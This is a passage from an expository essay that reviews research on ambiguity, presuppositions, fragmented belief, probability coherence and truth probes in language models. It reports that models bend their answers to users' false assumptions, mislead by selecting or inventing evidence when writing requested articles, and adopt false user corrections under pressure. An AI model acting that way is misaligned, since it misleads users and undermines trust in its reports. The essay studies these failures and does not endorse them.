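Researchers who test language models often call underspecified questions "ambiguous" too. AmbigQA, a collection that Sewon Min and colleagues published in 2020, takes questions that people typed into Google and adds clearer versions, each with its own answer. Su and Cardie report in *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) that over half of the original questions had several plausible answers. Alisa Liu and colleagues tested models on ambiguous sentences in AmbiEnt (2023), and the models of the time often did badly.

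Su and Cardie gave ten models 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, of which 575 were labelled ambiguous. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models said yes for 60 to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked to answer the questions, the models typically did so more than 95% of the time. The two Claude 3.5 models asked for clarification most often, but only in up to about 5% of their replies to ambiguous questions. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages raised average accuracy on these questions from 46% to 55% and made requests for clarification even rarer.

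Su and Cardie conclude that the models know about the ambiguity but don't show it. It is doubtful that they know, because some of them also called most of the unambiguous questions ambiguous when they had no passages to consult. GPT-4 had the opposite bias, and was right about 90% of the unambiguous questions but recognised only 15 to 27% of the ambiguous ones. The models may also have rarely asked for clarification partly because the task required them to answer directly. The newest of the ten models was GPT-4.1, from 2025, and later systems may ask more often.

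A smaller experiment gives better evidence that a model can recognise ambiguity and then ignore it. *Can LLMs Detect Ambiguous Plural Reference?* (2025) tested whether Aya-Expanse-8B and Qwen2.5-7B could detect when the pronoun "it" was ambiguous. They correctly labelled every ambiguous case and 97.7% of the unambiguous control sentences. Yet when they had to choose what "it" referred to from a list, they almost never picked the option that left the referent open.

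### Which readings a model can reach

A model might answer only one reading of a question because it overlooks the others or because it doesn't know their answers. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, largely remove the second explanation by putting the relevant facts in the prompt. For example, one request to a film database is "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", where the budget may apply to both kinds of film or only to the thrillers. Saparina and Lapata say that language models often commit to one reading without mentioning the ambiguity. They told the models to look for ambiguity and list every interpretation with its answer, then counted how often the list was complete. They didn't measure how often models commit to one reading in ordinary use.

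They also trained a small model, Qwen3 4B, by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. The reward rose with the share of valid answers the model found to an ambiguous request, and fell if the model added superfluous answers to an unambiguous one. The table gives the share of ambiguous requests for which each model found all the valid answers.

| Test | Qwen3 4B, instructions only | Qwen3 235B, instructions only | Qwen3 4B after training |
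|---|---|---|---|
| Abg-CoQA: questions about a passage | 45.5% | 45.5% | 61.0% |
| Ambrosia: database requests | 3.8% | 18.3% | 74.1% |
| AmbiQT: requests to other databases, not used in training | 9.3% | 38.2% | 49.1% |

The 3.8% looks worse than it is, because without training the small model found the right answer to only 22% of the unambiguous requests in Ambrosia. Much of its trouble was with writing database queries at all. The large model's results are more informative because it got 74% of the unambiguous requests right. Ambiguous requests had 2.3 valid answers on average. If the large model had made mistakes at its usual rate, independently for each answer, it would have found the full set about half the time. It did so only 18% of the time, so it was missing readings as well as making errors. Drawing several separate answers from a model didn't recover the missing readings.

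The trained model still read extra interpretations into unambiguous questions about a passage. As a result, only about 41% of its answers to these questions were correct, much the same as before training.

When models answer from memory, the same question can leave two models with different sets of answers to choose from. For example, the question of who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book* can be answered with Sterling Holloway, from the 1967 film, or Scarlett Johansson, from the 2016 one. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) uses "world ambiguity" for the number of correct answers a question allows and "model ambiguity" for the number a given model can supply. To measure model ambiguity, the researchers asked the model clarified versions of each question, such as one that names the 1967 film, ten times each. They counted an answer as one the model could supply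 if the model gave it at least nine times.

Tang and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B-A3B, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. The more capable models could reach more of the readings, but even the strongest fell well short of reaching them all. The researchers also compared the answers each model could reach with those it gave when asked the original, ambiguous question. On 100 questions whose answers they had checked by hand, GPT-5.5 listed on average 69% of the answers within its reach when asked for every plausible one. When asked fifty separate times for a single answer, it gave 58% of them. A model that never mentions Sterling Holloway may therefore still know that he voiced the snake in 1967.

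In Tang and colleagues' method for finding these answers, the model lists plausible answers, writes a clarified question for each, and then answers the clarified questions. The method keeps an answer only if the model gives it again at least six times out of ten. With GPT-5.4-mini, 82% of the items on the final list were correct, compared with 60% when the model was asked for a list once. The share of reachable answers that it found hardly changed. GPT-5.5 gained little. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the method also keeps an error if the model repeats it consistently.

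They argue that a model should ask for clarification only if it can reach at least two answers, because otherwise it has no alternative to offer. This is too strict, because a model may know that there are two films but know the cast of only one. It could still ask which film the user meant, or at least name the film in its answer.

Tang and colleagues also found faults in AmbigQA that affect Su and Cardie's results. Its annotators sometimes produced extra answers by changing the question. For example, they split "What is the latest version of iPhone software?" by year, although "latest" refers to a single version. Some of the models' supposed failures to recognise ambiguity may therefore have been correct judgements that the question was unambiguous.

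### Vague words and truth-value gaps

Experiments on vague words have mostly asked models to attach numbers to them or to judge when they apply. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026), Claude Haiku turned ten intensity words, such as "slightly" and "somewhat", into numerical allocations. It compressed the scale, giving different words similar allocations. The experiment had no human participants, so we can't tell whether the model is wrong or the words really are that close in meaning. *VAQUUM* (2025) includes human judgements of whether words such as "few" and "many" suit the number of objects in a picture. How closely the models agreed with people depended on how the models were tested.

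*Neither True nor False* (Nakshbandi, An and colleagues, 2026) directly tests the verdict "neither" on a related problem. If five patients took a drug and only three improved, "The patients improved" doesn't seem true, but neither does "The patients didn't improve". Supervaluation is one explanation. If "the patients" can mean either "all the patients" or "some of the patients", each sentence is true on one interpretation and false on the other, so neither sentence is true or false. This isn't vagueness about numbers, because the prompt gives the exact number of patients who improved.

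Nakshbandi and colleagues wrote 100 scenarios of this kind and had seven open models with 7 to 9 billion weights judge each sentence "true", "false" or "neither". The models answered "neither" for both sentences in only 5% of scenarios on average, and the best, Gemma-2, did so in 15%. Four of the seven most often called both sentences false. But the models judged "All the patients improved" and "Not all the patients improved" correctly at least 96% of the time.

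People differ less from the models than these figures suggest. In an earlier experiment that allowed only two verdicts, 23 of 25 adults rejected both sentences, as the models tended to do. The difference appears when adults can also answer "neither", which they often do.

The models chose "neither" in 8% of cases for the negative sentence, compared with 40% for the positive one. *Evaluating statistical language models as pragmatic reasoners* (2023) had already reported that models often gave human-like estimates for adjectives such as "strong" but could depart from human judgements when a sentence contained a negation.

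The models' explanations suggest that they can call both a sentence and its negation false without having an inconsistent picture of the patients. They restated the positive sentence as "all the patients improved" and the negative one as "none of them improved", and both of those are false of the same five people. When Nakshbandi and colleagues added the rule for such sentences to the prompt, Yi-1.5 went from answering "neither" for both in 1% of scenarios to 56%, and Llama-3.1 went from calling both false in 54% to 99%. The prompt contained the facts about the patients each time, so the rule changed how the models assigned the labels.

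### False presuppositions

*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tested how readily models accept false assumptions built into a question. It turned about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge, some true and some false, into five prompts each. The mildest prompt asked neutrally whether the claim was true. Others presupposed the claim to varying degrees, and the strongest demanded an article with evidence to support it.

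The models included GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model GPT-OSS 20B, as of December 2025. Writing out intermediate reasoning raised their overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points. Averaged over all five kinds of prompt, they still failed to reject false claims in 26% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 42% of cases (GPT-OSS 20B at its medium setting). For the strongest prompts, they failed in 37 to 70% of cases.

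The strongest prompts measure compliance as well as belief, since a model can write a one-sided article about something it would deny if asked. Sathyanathan and colleagues examined 240 responses that supported false claims, along with the reasoning that led to them. In 43% of cases, the model had selected supporting information, left out contrary evidence or misrepresented facts, which is hard to explain as simple ignorance. The model invented evidence in about 12% of cases, almost always when the user had asked for an article.

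Questions about things that don't exist are closer to the one about Einstein's second prize. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) reports on a small model that runs on the user's device. Given 110 questions with false premises, the model invented an answer to 69% and declined to answer the rest. Comparable models invented answers at rates at least 40 percentage points lower, so small models differ in how often they do this.

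Making a model more suspicious of presuppositions can also do harm, because most real questions have true ones. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) argues that many tests contain far too large a share of false presuppositions. A system that checks presuppositions badly can score well on those tests and still give worse answers to ordinary questions.

As with the reply about Sydney, a model that answers that Einstein's second Nobel Prize was also for physics may only be following the user's assumption that he won two. Asking "How many Nobel Prizes did Einstein win?" would help to check this, because that question doesn't assume a second prize.

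### A default interpretation

Suppose an assistant answers "no" to "Has Mercury ever orbited the Earth?" in a thousand separate chats. This shows that it interprets "Mercury" as the planet by default, but not that it has a default world model. A single body of information could include both the planet's orbit and John Glenn's flight in a Mercury spacecraft, and the assistant might describe the flight correctly as soon as a user mentioned the spacecraft. A program with several conflicting bodies of information could also have the same default interpretation.

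Varying answers are no easier to interpret. Halpern and Kets consider structures in which agents start with the same beliefs but interpret words differently. They show how to convert such a structure into one in which the agents interpret words the same way but start with different beliefs, while keeping the same sentences true. If we treat a language model in two chats as two agents, it could answer "yes" in one and "no" in the other either because it interprets the words differently or because its beliefs differ between the chats.

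The conversion doesn't always work in the other direction, so ambiguity can't explain every disagreement. Halpern and Kets also prove a limit on how much disagreement rare differences in interpretation can explain. Suppose that two agents start with the same probabilities and interpret a sentence differently only in situations whose total probability is at most 5%. Then they can't both openly recognise that one gives the sentence a probability below 40% and the other a probability above 50%.

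Writing the intended meaning into the question also works as a test for Mercury. If the answers still conflict when the question says "the planet Mercury" and the assistant hasn't been asked to play a role, the ambiguous name isn't the cause of the conflict.

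## Whether the answers fit together across prompts

If a question names the planet, the place and the date, and nobody has asked the assistant to play a role, "yes" and "no" can't both be true answers to it. Conflicting answers under these conditions count against premise 3, which requires a model's answers to fit together across prompts. People's beliefs often don't fit together either, and philosophers have described them either as one picture of the world or as several pictures that guide a person at different times.

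### Belief as a set of worlds

In the tradition of Jaakko Hintikka and Robert Stalnaker, a person's beliefs correspond to the set of possible worlds she hasn't ruled out. She believes a proposition if it is true in every world in the set. In *Fragmented Models of Belief*, Egan calls such an account unified because the same set has to explain everything she does on the basis of her beliefs.

For example, if Ana, Ben and Cy all have different heights, there are six possible orders from tallest to shortest. Someone who believes that Ana is taller than Ben has ruled out three of them. If they also believe that Ben is taller than Cy, the only order left is Ana, Ben, Cy. Ana is taller than Cy in that order, so they count as believing this too, even if they have never compared the two. On this account, people believe everything that follows from their beliefs. If they also accepted that Cy is taller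 than Ana, no order would be left, and they would count as believing everything, because every proposition is trivially true throughout an empty set.

Replacing belief with degrees of belief doesn't remove the difficulty. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, imagine that Professor Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Watson solves a hard logic problem within seconds. Moriarty has carelessly left the answer on a note within Watson's reach. Watson should obviously look at the note. But the standard theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so it implies that Watson is already certain of the answer and would gain nothing by looking.

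Elga and Rayo show that a single set of degrees of belief can't respect every obvious implication without also respecting every implication that a chain of obvious steps can establish, which is a much stronger requirement. To respect an implication is to be at least as confident of the conclusion as of the premise. Suppose that A obviously implies B, B obviously implies C, and so on up to Z. Someone who respects every step is at least as confident of B as of A, of C as of B, and so on, and is therefore at least as confident of Z as of A. But the implication from A to Z may not be obvious at all, since long proofs consist of obvious steps.

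### Fragments and access tables

David Lewis described a different kind of failure in "Logic for Equivocators" (1982). He had once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs can't all be true, and inconsistent beliefs logically imply every claim, yet Lewis plainly didn't believe everything. He thought his beliefs had been divided into fragments, each of them consistent, and that different fragments guided him in different situations. Egan adds that Lewis would have pointed along the tracks to show north when he was on the train, and at right angles to the street when he was on Nassau Street. The fragment hypothesis applies the same idea to language models.

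Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, represent such a person with an access table. Each row matches a type of situation that calls for information, called a condition of elicitation, with the information available to the person in that situation. In their later paper, the information in each row is a coherent set of probabilities, and a perfectly coherent person needs only one row.

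Rows can differ in two ways. The first is a failure of access, in which one row of a person's table contains information that another row lacks. For example, Jack has a neighbour called Beatrice Ogden, who lives in apartment 23-H. If someone asks him how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he replies at once that she is the person in 23-H, but if someone asks who lives in 23-H, he can't answer.

The second example is a witness to a crime. She confidently picks out men with thin, bearded faces from a line-up, but when she works with a police artist, she just as confidently produces a sketch of a fat, beardless face. Each row of her table contains information about the culprit, but the contents of the two rows conflict. It isn't enough to say that she is confused about the beard, because a second witness might be just as confused but do the opposite, picking out beardless men and describing a bearded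 one to the artist.

Missing answers are compatible with the single-model hypothesis. Jack may have one consistent picture of his building and sometimes be unable to retrieve part of it. A telephone directory likewise contains everything needed to find out whose number 545-3899 is, but a reader who starts from the number has to search every page. Contradictory answers, like those of the witness who has no single picture of the culprit's face, count against the hypothesis unless something other than the model's information explains them.

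An access table describes what information a person can use, but not how her brain stores it. Elga and Rayo borrow a comparison from the logician Rohit Parikh, in which a customer who wants a book quickly doesn't care whether the shop takes it from a warehouse or prints it on demand. So even if a language model's answers all fitted one row, they would support premise 3 but not premise 4.

### A table for a language model

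For a language model, the conditions of elicitation are kinds of prompt. Here is a table for an invented model, limited to one fact:

| Kind of prompt | Answer | Information available |
|---|---|---|
| A direct question about the capital of Australia | "Canberra" | The capital is Canberra |
| A story in which a traveller lands in Australia and visits the capital, followed by a question about where she is | "I don't know" | Nothing relevant |
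| A direct question after the user has insisted on Sydney | "Sydney" | The capital is Sydney |

The second row differs from the first in the same way that Jack's two rows differ, while the third contradicts the first. But the third row may be wrong about the information available. Elga and Rayo predict what people do from their information together with their desires. If post-training has made a model inclined to agree with users, it might answer "Sydney" even though the information that the capital is Canberra is still available to it. In that case the third row should also have "Canberra", because only the aim of the answer has changed. Further questions could show whether that information is still available, provided that they don't also invite agreement.

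Yes/no questions need particular care. Egan describes Lucille, who can't name the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music* but says "yes, of course" when asked whether the name was Gretl. She recognises a name she can't recall, as people often do. A language model that gave the same answers might know the name but fail to access it when asked the open question, or it might say "yes" to any plausible name, so testers should also ask it about a plausible wrong name.

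The main risk in using such tables is triviality. Suppose a researcher puts 100 yes/no questions to a model in ten kinds of prompt and collects 1,000 answers. If every prompt can have its own row, some table will fit any set of answers, even one produced by coin tosses. Elga and Rayo acknowledge that a table with very specific conditions would be just a list of dispositions. They ask for conditions fine enough to account for most of a person's rational behaviour, but coarse enough to describe it systematically.

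An experiment needs stricter limits than that. The researcher should choose a small number of rows before seeing the answers, and the table should predict answers to new questions. For example, a table might have one row for prompts in which the user has pushed a false answer and one for all other prompts. If nine of the ten kinds of prompt involve no such pressure, the table predicts that the model will answer each question the same way under all nine. Different answers across the nine would be evidence against the table, even if the researcher could account for them by adding a third row afterwards.

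A single body of information can fit any set of answers. Smolin and Wilder point out that one number can encode arbitrary behaviour if nothing restricts how it does so. For example, the digits after the decimal point in 0.1011 could record the answers "yes, no, yes, yes" to four prompts. Finding that one number accounts for a model's answers is therefore informative only if the relation between the number and the answers is simple.

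### One degree of belief per case

Smolin and Wilder imposed such a restriction. In the study described earlier, they gave language models 16 prompts about each case, such as a patient who might have kidney disease. One prompt asked for a probability as a number. Two offered five options, either phrases from "very unlikely" to "very likely" or ranges of probability. The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient.

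Twelve of the 13 decisions came in matched sets of three. In one version, the model was told to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 20%. In another, it was offered a bet that would gain four points if the patient had the disease and lose one point otherwise. At a probability of 20%, the average gain (0.2 × 4) equals the average loss (0.8 × 1), so a bettor who cares only about points should accept above 20% and decline below it. In the third, the model was told that missing a case was four times as bad as screening a healthy patient, which gives the same threshold. The other three sets used thresholds of 5%, 10% and 33.3%.

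The statistical model assigns each case a number z between 0 and 1, which stands for the language model's degree of belief. For each kind of decision it assumes that

log-odds of "yes" = α + β × log-odds of z, with β greater than 0,

where the log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The values of α and β can differ between kinds of prompt but are the same for every case. A higher degree of belief must therefore always make "yes" more likely, which rules out tricks like the one with the digits. The probabilities that the language model reports have to scatter around z itself.

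Smolin and Wilder estimated these values on most of the cases and set aside a fifth for testing. For each test case, they inferred z from the three reports of probability and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the reports. They measured success by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. For yes/no answers, this equals AUROC. The most capable models' scores of 80 to 95%, mentioned earlier, are concordance scores. The predictions also accounted for 60 to 90% of the variation in those models' answers. The nine models ranged from Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra.

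Adding a second number per case barely improved the predictions in any of the 27 combinations of model and field. It should have improved them if the model drew its probability reports from one body of information and its bets from another, and the two often disagreed. This is evidence against one version of the fragment hypothesis, in which the kind of response requested determines which fragment the model uses.

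The most capable language models also passed a harder test, which resembles the requirement that an access table predict new answers. The researchers fitted their statistical model to decisions from two of the three ways of setting a threshold, or from two of the three fields, and predicted decisions in the one left out. AUROC stayed close to 1 for the most capable language models, but predictions for the weaker ones became much less accurate.

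A model can be predictable in this sense even if its answers look inconsistent. Suppose it gives an event a probability of 60% but refuses a bet that pays two to one. A single degree of belief can explain both answers if the model is cautious about betting and accepts such bets only when that degree is above 70%. Weaker models often required a higher degree of belief before they would bet, but this difference between framings had largely disappeared in the strongest model. For the best models, asking for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other responses combined.

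In a further experiment, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per field, then asked for a probability five times after each piece. Typically, about half of the variation in the probabilities for a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. The weights and the facts were the same throughout, so the probabilities were partly formed as the models wrote, rather than simply looked up from a ready-made belief.

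The study's main limit is that it tests consistency only within each case. If a model gave the three incompatible yes answers about Ana, Ben and Cy in all 16 formats, the method would not detect the conflict, because it would infer a separate, stable degree of belief for each question.

### Probabilities that do not add up

Research on whether answers to different questions fit together is less favourable to premise 3. Zhu and Griffiths (2024) reported that language models make incoherent probability judgements, and Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in "LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian" (2026). A Bayesian reasoner's degrees of belief obey the rules of probability and change with the evidence as those rules require. Smolin and Wilder, who cite both papers, remark that people break the same rules.

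Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested one of these rules on medical questions. If we divide patients into groups, the overall probability of illness has to equal the average of the probabilities in the groups, weighted by how likely a patient is to belong to each:

P(ill) = P(ill if active) × P(active) + P(ill if inactive) × P(inactive).

Suppose a model answers that 40% of patients with a certain profile are physically active, and that the risk of disease is 10% for the active patients and 20% for the inactive ones. The overall risk must then be 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 20% = 16%. If the model answers 25% when the prompt doesn't mention activity, at least one of its four answers is wrong.

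Yamin and colleagues put such questions to GPT-5 (at minimal and high reasoning effort), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, and compared them with a conventional statistical program trained on the true frequencies. The language models typically broke the rule by a substantially larger margin than the program, and none was consistently the best. Models that did well when the researchers compared their probabilities with their decisions did not necessarily do well on this test.

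In Elga and Rayo's theory, the probabilities in any one row obey the rules, so numbers like those in the example can't all come from the same row. Giving the model separate rows for prompts that do and don't mention physical activity would make the table trivial, because the same reasoning would require a new row for every detail of a patient's history. It seems more likely that the model, like people answering such questions quickly, makes a rough estimate each time and doesn't calculate one number from the others. The estimates could still be based on a single body of information, even if it doesn't contain probabilities. Smolin and Wilder similarly suggest that the decisions of less capable models follow a degree of belief that need not match any probability the models state.

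### What a stated probability leaves out

Yamin and colleagues also tested whether the probability a model states contains all the information it uses to make a decision. In one chat the model read a description of a patient and estimated the probability that the patient had a condition. In another it read the same description and had to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. Each of the four tasks had 200 patients, and the researchers repeated each prompt five times. Two tasks used real data on heart disease and diabetes, and two used simulated cases of children with fever or persistent crying.

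The test compares patients to whom the model assigned the same probability of illness, such as 30%. If that probability reflects all the information the model used, the patients it diagnosed as ill should be no more likely to be ill than the others. If they are ill more often, the model used some information in its diagnosis that the probability didn't reflect. The test allows any weighting of missed diagnoses against false alarms, provided the weighting is the same for every patient. Without that restriction, any pattern of decisions could be rational, and the test couldn't rule anything out.

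All 16 combinations of model and task failed, but by different amounts. Adding the model's diagnosis to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting illness by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout and 5 to 6% for the other three models, though for two of those three the uncertainty was too great to exclude zero. In 15 of the 16 combinations, the results were still consistent with the model being no less likely to diagnose the condition when it gave a higher probability.

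This looks more like a model failing to access some of its information than holding contradictory information. The diagnosis reflects something about the patient that the stated probability doesn't, but the two need not contradict each other. Rounding could explain part of the effect, since a model that reports both 27% and 33% as 30% leaves out information that may still affect its decision. Even a perfect result would not have proved that a model believes what it states, because a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could pass the same test.

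Smaller models have a cruder problem. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested six models with up to 12 billion weights on 200 cases from 20 datasets. One case described a student who had passed none of nine university courses. The model first estimated the probability that the student would drop out. In a new chat, it saw the same description along with the costs of giving unnecessary support and of failing to prevent a dropout, and had to estimate the probability again and make a decision.

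The costs don't affect whether the student drops out, but the models changed their probabilities when they saw the costs. They also made decisions that contradicted the new probabilities. The change in probabilities is a conflict because the model gives different probabilities for the same event on the same evidence. The researchers compared this change with the ordinary variation between repeated answers. Fine-tuning made the models much more coherent, even in fields and with descriptions absent from their training. The training examples contained each model's own earlier estimates and the decisions that followed from them, never the true outcomes, so the models didn't need to learn more about students or patients to become more consistent.

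### Facts that some prompts fail to reach

A simpler test of access is to ask for a well-known fact in different ways. *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Liu, Xiong and Schütze, 2026) compared direct questions, such as one about the capital of Germany, with short stories in which a traveller arrives in Germany and heads for the political capital. The study covered 1,742 facts of nine kinds in five languages and tested nine open base models with 1 to 12 billion weights. Each prompt began with three worked examples.

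Accuracy was generally lower with the stories, though the effect varied a lot. In English, Gemma 3 12B named 93% of capitals when asked directly but only 80% after a story. It missed 43 of the 336 capitals only in the story version. Llama 3.1 8B missed 13 this way. Qwen3 4B missed 10, but its total score rose slightly, so it must have named about 13 after a story that it had missed when asked directly. Neither form of the question therefore shows everything that model can recall.

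These results fit Jack's case well, since the fact is available in one condition and not in another. But the scoring doesn't distinguish failing to access the fact from giving a conflicting answer. A reply counted as correct only if it began with the expected word, so a refusal, a wrong city and a sentence that named the right city later were all scored as the same failure. For a few countries, the story may also change the question. The capital of the Netherlands is Amsterdam, but a "political capital" could be The Hague, where the government sits.

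When Liu and colleagues gave the traveller an English, Arabic, Japanese, Korean or Chinese name in the English stories, each model's overall accuracy typically stayed within about one percentage point. This is a useful control, although individual answers can change while overall accuracy stays stable, as they did in the experiment with today's date.

The language of the question mattered much more. Llama 3.1 8B gave the right capital in 92% of direct questions in English, 77% in Japanese, 74% in Arabic, 70% in Korean and 68% in Chinese. So for at least 24% of the capitals, it answered correctly in English but not in Chinese. The gap was much smaller for questions about a person's native language, where it scored 95% in English and between 89% and 94% in the other languages. Some of the failures may be due to spelling, because a foreign name can have more than one written form in Chinese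 or Japanese.

As with the disputed territories, these gaps don't show that each language has its own store of facts, because a model might reach a single store more easily in English. If the model gave the same wrong capital in English and Chinese, that would point to a shared source, like the repeated mistakes that Wolfram and Schein found in gpt-4o. If it confidently named different capitals, the content itself would conflict, but accuracy alone can't show which of these happened.

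### Facts in memory and facts in the prompt

*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested language models on prompts that contain a false statement, such as that the capital of Poland is London, followed by a request for the capital of Poland. The study covered 31 models, from a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights to Qwen3 with 32 billion. It used 47,299 prompts about capitals and smaller sets about athletes, authors, companies and official languages.

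On average, the models gave the remembered capital 30% of the time. Larger models tended to give it more often, with a correlation of 0.48 between model size and the share of remembered capitals. Of the 31 models, 17 also gave it more often for countries that people mention frequently, but the largest model did not.

Fouilhé and colleagues also asked for each fact without the false statement, to check whether the models could recall it at all. Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights, and all the GPT-2 models, recalled none of the books' authors, so their acceptance of a false author isn't evidence of how they handle conflicting answers. But models with at least 1.4 billion weights recalled 85% or more of the capitals, so for capitals the false statement did compete with an answer the models could already give.

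Which answer won depended heavily on details that should have been irrelevant:

- Rewording the question after the same false statement changed how often a model gave the remembered answer by as much as 80 percentage points according to the paper's abstract, and 95 according to its detailed results.
- For Pythia 2.8B, inserting a passage of about 100 words on plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of answers that followed the false statement from 29% to 93%. In some Qwen3 and Ministral-3 models, a passage of the same length lowered that share by 28 to 39 points.
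- Post-training made Ministral-3 Instruct rely on memory for capitals 41 points more often, but made Qwen3 models do so 10 points less often.

Not every "London" is a contradiction, because a prompt can supply news that the training text lacks. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of the 2026 World Cup final, in which Spain beat Argentina. A model with older training text has to follow the prompt to name the champions correctly. The statement about London might also be a supposition or the start of a story, and the prompt doesn't settle which. The circumstance of evaluation is then unclear, and premise 3 applies only to prompts that share one.

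The sensitivity to wording is harder to justify, because a passage about plant cells doesn't change the status of the false statement. But this is evidence about what determines whether a model answers from its memory or its prompt. Fouilhé and colleagues distinguish a conflict between memory and prompt from a conflict within memory, where differently phrased questions bring out contradictory stored facts. Only a conflict within memory would show that the weights contain more than one model of the world, since a false answer from the prompt has a source outside the weights.

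### After a false correction

A user can also supply the false statement after the model has given the right answer. *Knowledge After Collapse* (Dutta, Patil and Bajaj, 2026) tested this on eight small, locally run models, starting with 1,500 factual questions. For each model, the researchers kept only the questions it answered correctly in both the original wording and a paraphrase, which left between 22 and 313. The user then contradicted the model, asserted a particular wrong answer, repeated it and finally appealed to an authority. As soon as the model adopted the wrong answer, the researchers saved the conversation and continued it in several separate ways.

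All eight models adopted the wrong answer in more than half of the cases, and five did so in about 90% or more. On 78 questions that three Qwen 3.5 models could all answer at first, the model with 9 billion weights adopted the wrong answer 45 percentage points less often than the one with 2 billion.

Two models that gave in almost equally often behaved very differently afterwards. A version of DeepSeek R1 with 7 billion weights adopted the wrong answer to 62 of 67 questions, but answered all 62 correctly when asked again in the same conversation. Llama 3.2 3B adopted the wrong answer to 300 of 313 questions and then answered only 24 correctly in the same conversation, though it answered 267 correctly in a new one. The DeepSeek model gave in only momentarily, while the wrong answer seems to have affected Llama until the conversation ended.

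The wording of the last question differed between these two conditions, so Dutta and colleagues ran a controlled comparison on 46 of Llama's cases. Llama answered 16 correctly with the full conversation in the prompt, and 42 when the history contained only the original question and a neutral acknowledgement. The weights were the same in both conditions, so the model could still produce the right answers, and the conversation determined whether it did.

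Some of the effect may not come from the false correction. In an earlier run, the researchers removed the user's claims and left only the first question and the model's correct answer. Llama then got 23 of the 46 right, compared with 42 when there was no history. The final prompt told it to answer from its own knowledge and disregard any earlier claims. The only earlier claim was its own correct answer, so the instruction may have led it to disregard that answer.

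The earlier run included five models and 126 conversations with the full history. When asked again, the models answered correctly 68 times, repeated the false answer 20 times, declined to answer or hedged 36 times, and were wrong in some other way twice. In more than half of the failures, therefore, the model gave no firm answer rather than one that conflicted with the truth, a distinction that an evaluation recording only right and wrong answers would have missed.

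Llama was the only one of the five models for which the difference between the full history and an empty one remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Six other models, which the researchers used through outside providers, adopted a false answer 87 times. They then answered 79 of these questions correctly in the same conversation and 75 in a new one, so starting again didn't help. An audit of 690 questions left only 457 fit for use, but Llama showed the same kind of gap on a set of 300 audited questions, answering 29% correctly in the same conversation and 86% in a new one.

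A table with two rows, one for conversations in which Llama has accepted a false correction and one for all others, would capture much of its behaviour without being trivial. But the 20 repeated false answers don't establish that the first row contains a fragment, meaning a consistent body of information in which the false answer is true. The follow-up questions only asked for the same fact again, in the same words or in others. Only questions about what follows from the false answer, such as where the parliament meets if Sydney is the capital, could distinguish a fragment from a word that Llama had merely picked up from the conversation.

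## Whether there is one internal signal for truth

After Llama 3.2 3B accepted a false correction, it often failed to give the right answer for the rest of the conversation, although the same weights produced that answer in a new conversation. Its replies don't show whether anything inside the program still marked the false answer as false. Premise 4 of the argument for a single world model is that one internal body of information best explains why a model's answers fit together. Researchers have to look at the activations to test this premise, and many have looked for a signal that separates true statements from false ones.

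### How a truth probe works

To make a truth probe, the kind of simple classifier that Bae used on the circular statements, researchers usually proceed as follows:

1. Collect statements and label each one true or false, such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia" (true) and "Sydney is the capital of Australia" (false).
2. Run each statement through the language model and record the activations at one layer, often at the last word. Each statement then corresponds to a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Llama-3.1-8B.
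3. Find a linear rule that separates the two groups. The rule multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results, and a high total counts as "true". The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations.
4. Test the rule on a new topic, for example by training it on capitals and testing it on arithmetic. A probe that has only learned something about capitals should fail.

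The simplest way to find the direction is to subtract the average activations of the false statements from those of the true ones. Suppose a layer has only two units, and the averages are (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 1) for false ones. The direction is then (2, 0), so the probe ignores the second unit. If a new statement has activations (2.5, 4), subtracting the overall average, (2, 1), leaves (0.5, 3). The probe multiplies each of these numbers by the matching number in the direction and adds the results, which gives 2 × 0.5 + 0 × 3 = 1. The logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, converts this to 0.73, which the researchers treat as the probability that the statement is true.

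The probe has to be a simple classifier because a complicated one might work out the answers itself. In the recorded talk *Language Models as World Models*, Andreas (2024) explains that any success would then be evidence about the classifier, not the language model.

Collin Burns and colleagues introduced a probe that needs no labels. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, describe how it works. The researchers pair each statement with its negation and look for a direction that satisfies

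p(statement) + p(negation) = 1.

A probe could satisfy this trivially by giving everything a probability of 0.5. Training therefore minimises the average of two penalties added together:

(1 − p(statement) − p(negation))² + (the smaller of the two probabilities)².

The pair 0.9 and 0.9 breaks the condition and has a penalty of 1.45. The pair 0.5 and 0.5 satisfies it but still has a penalty of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 has a penalty of only 0.01. Swapping 0.9 and 0.1 leaves the penalty unchanged, so the method separates statements into two groups without identifying which group is true.

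### The claim that one direction carries truth

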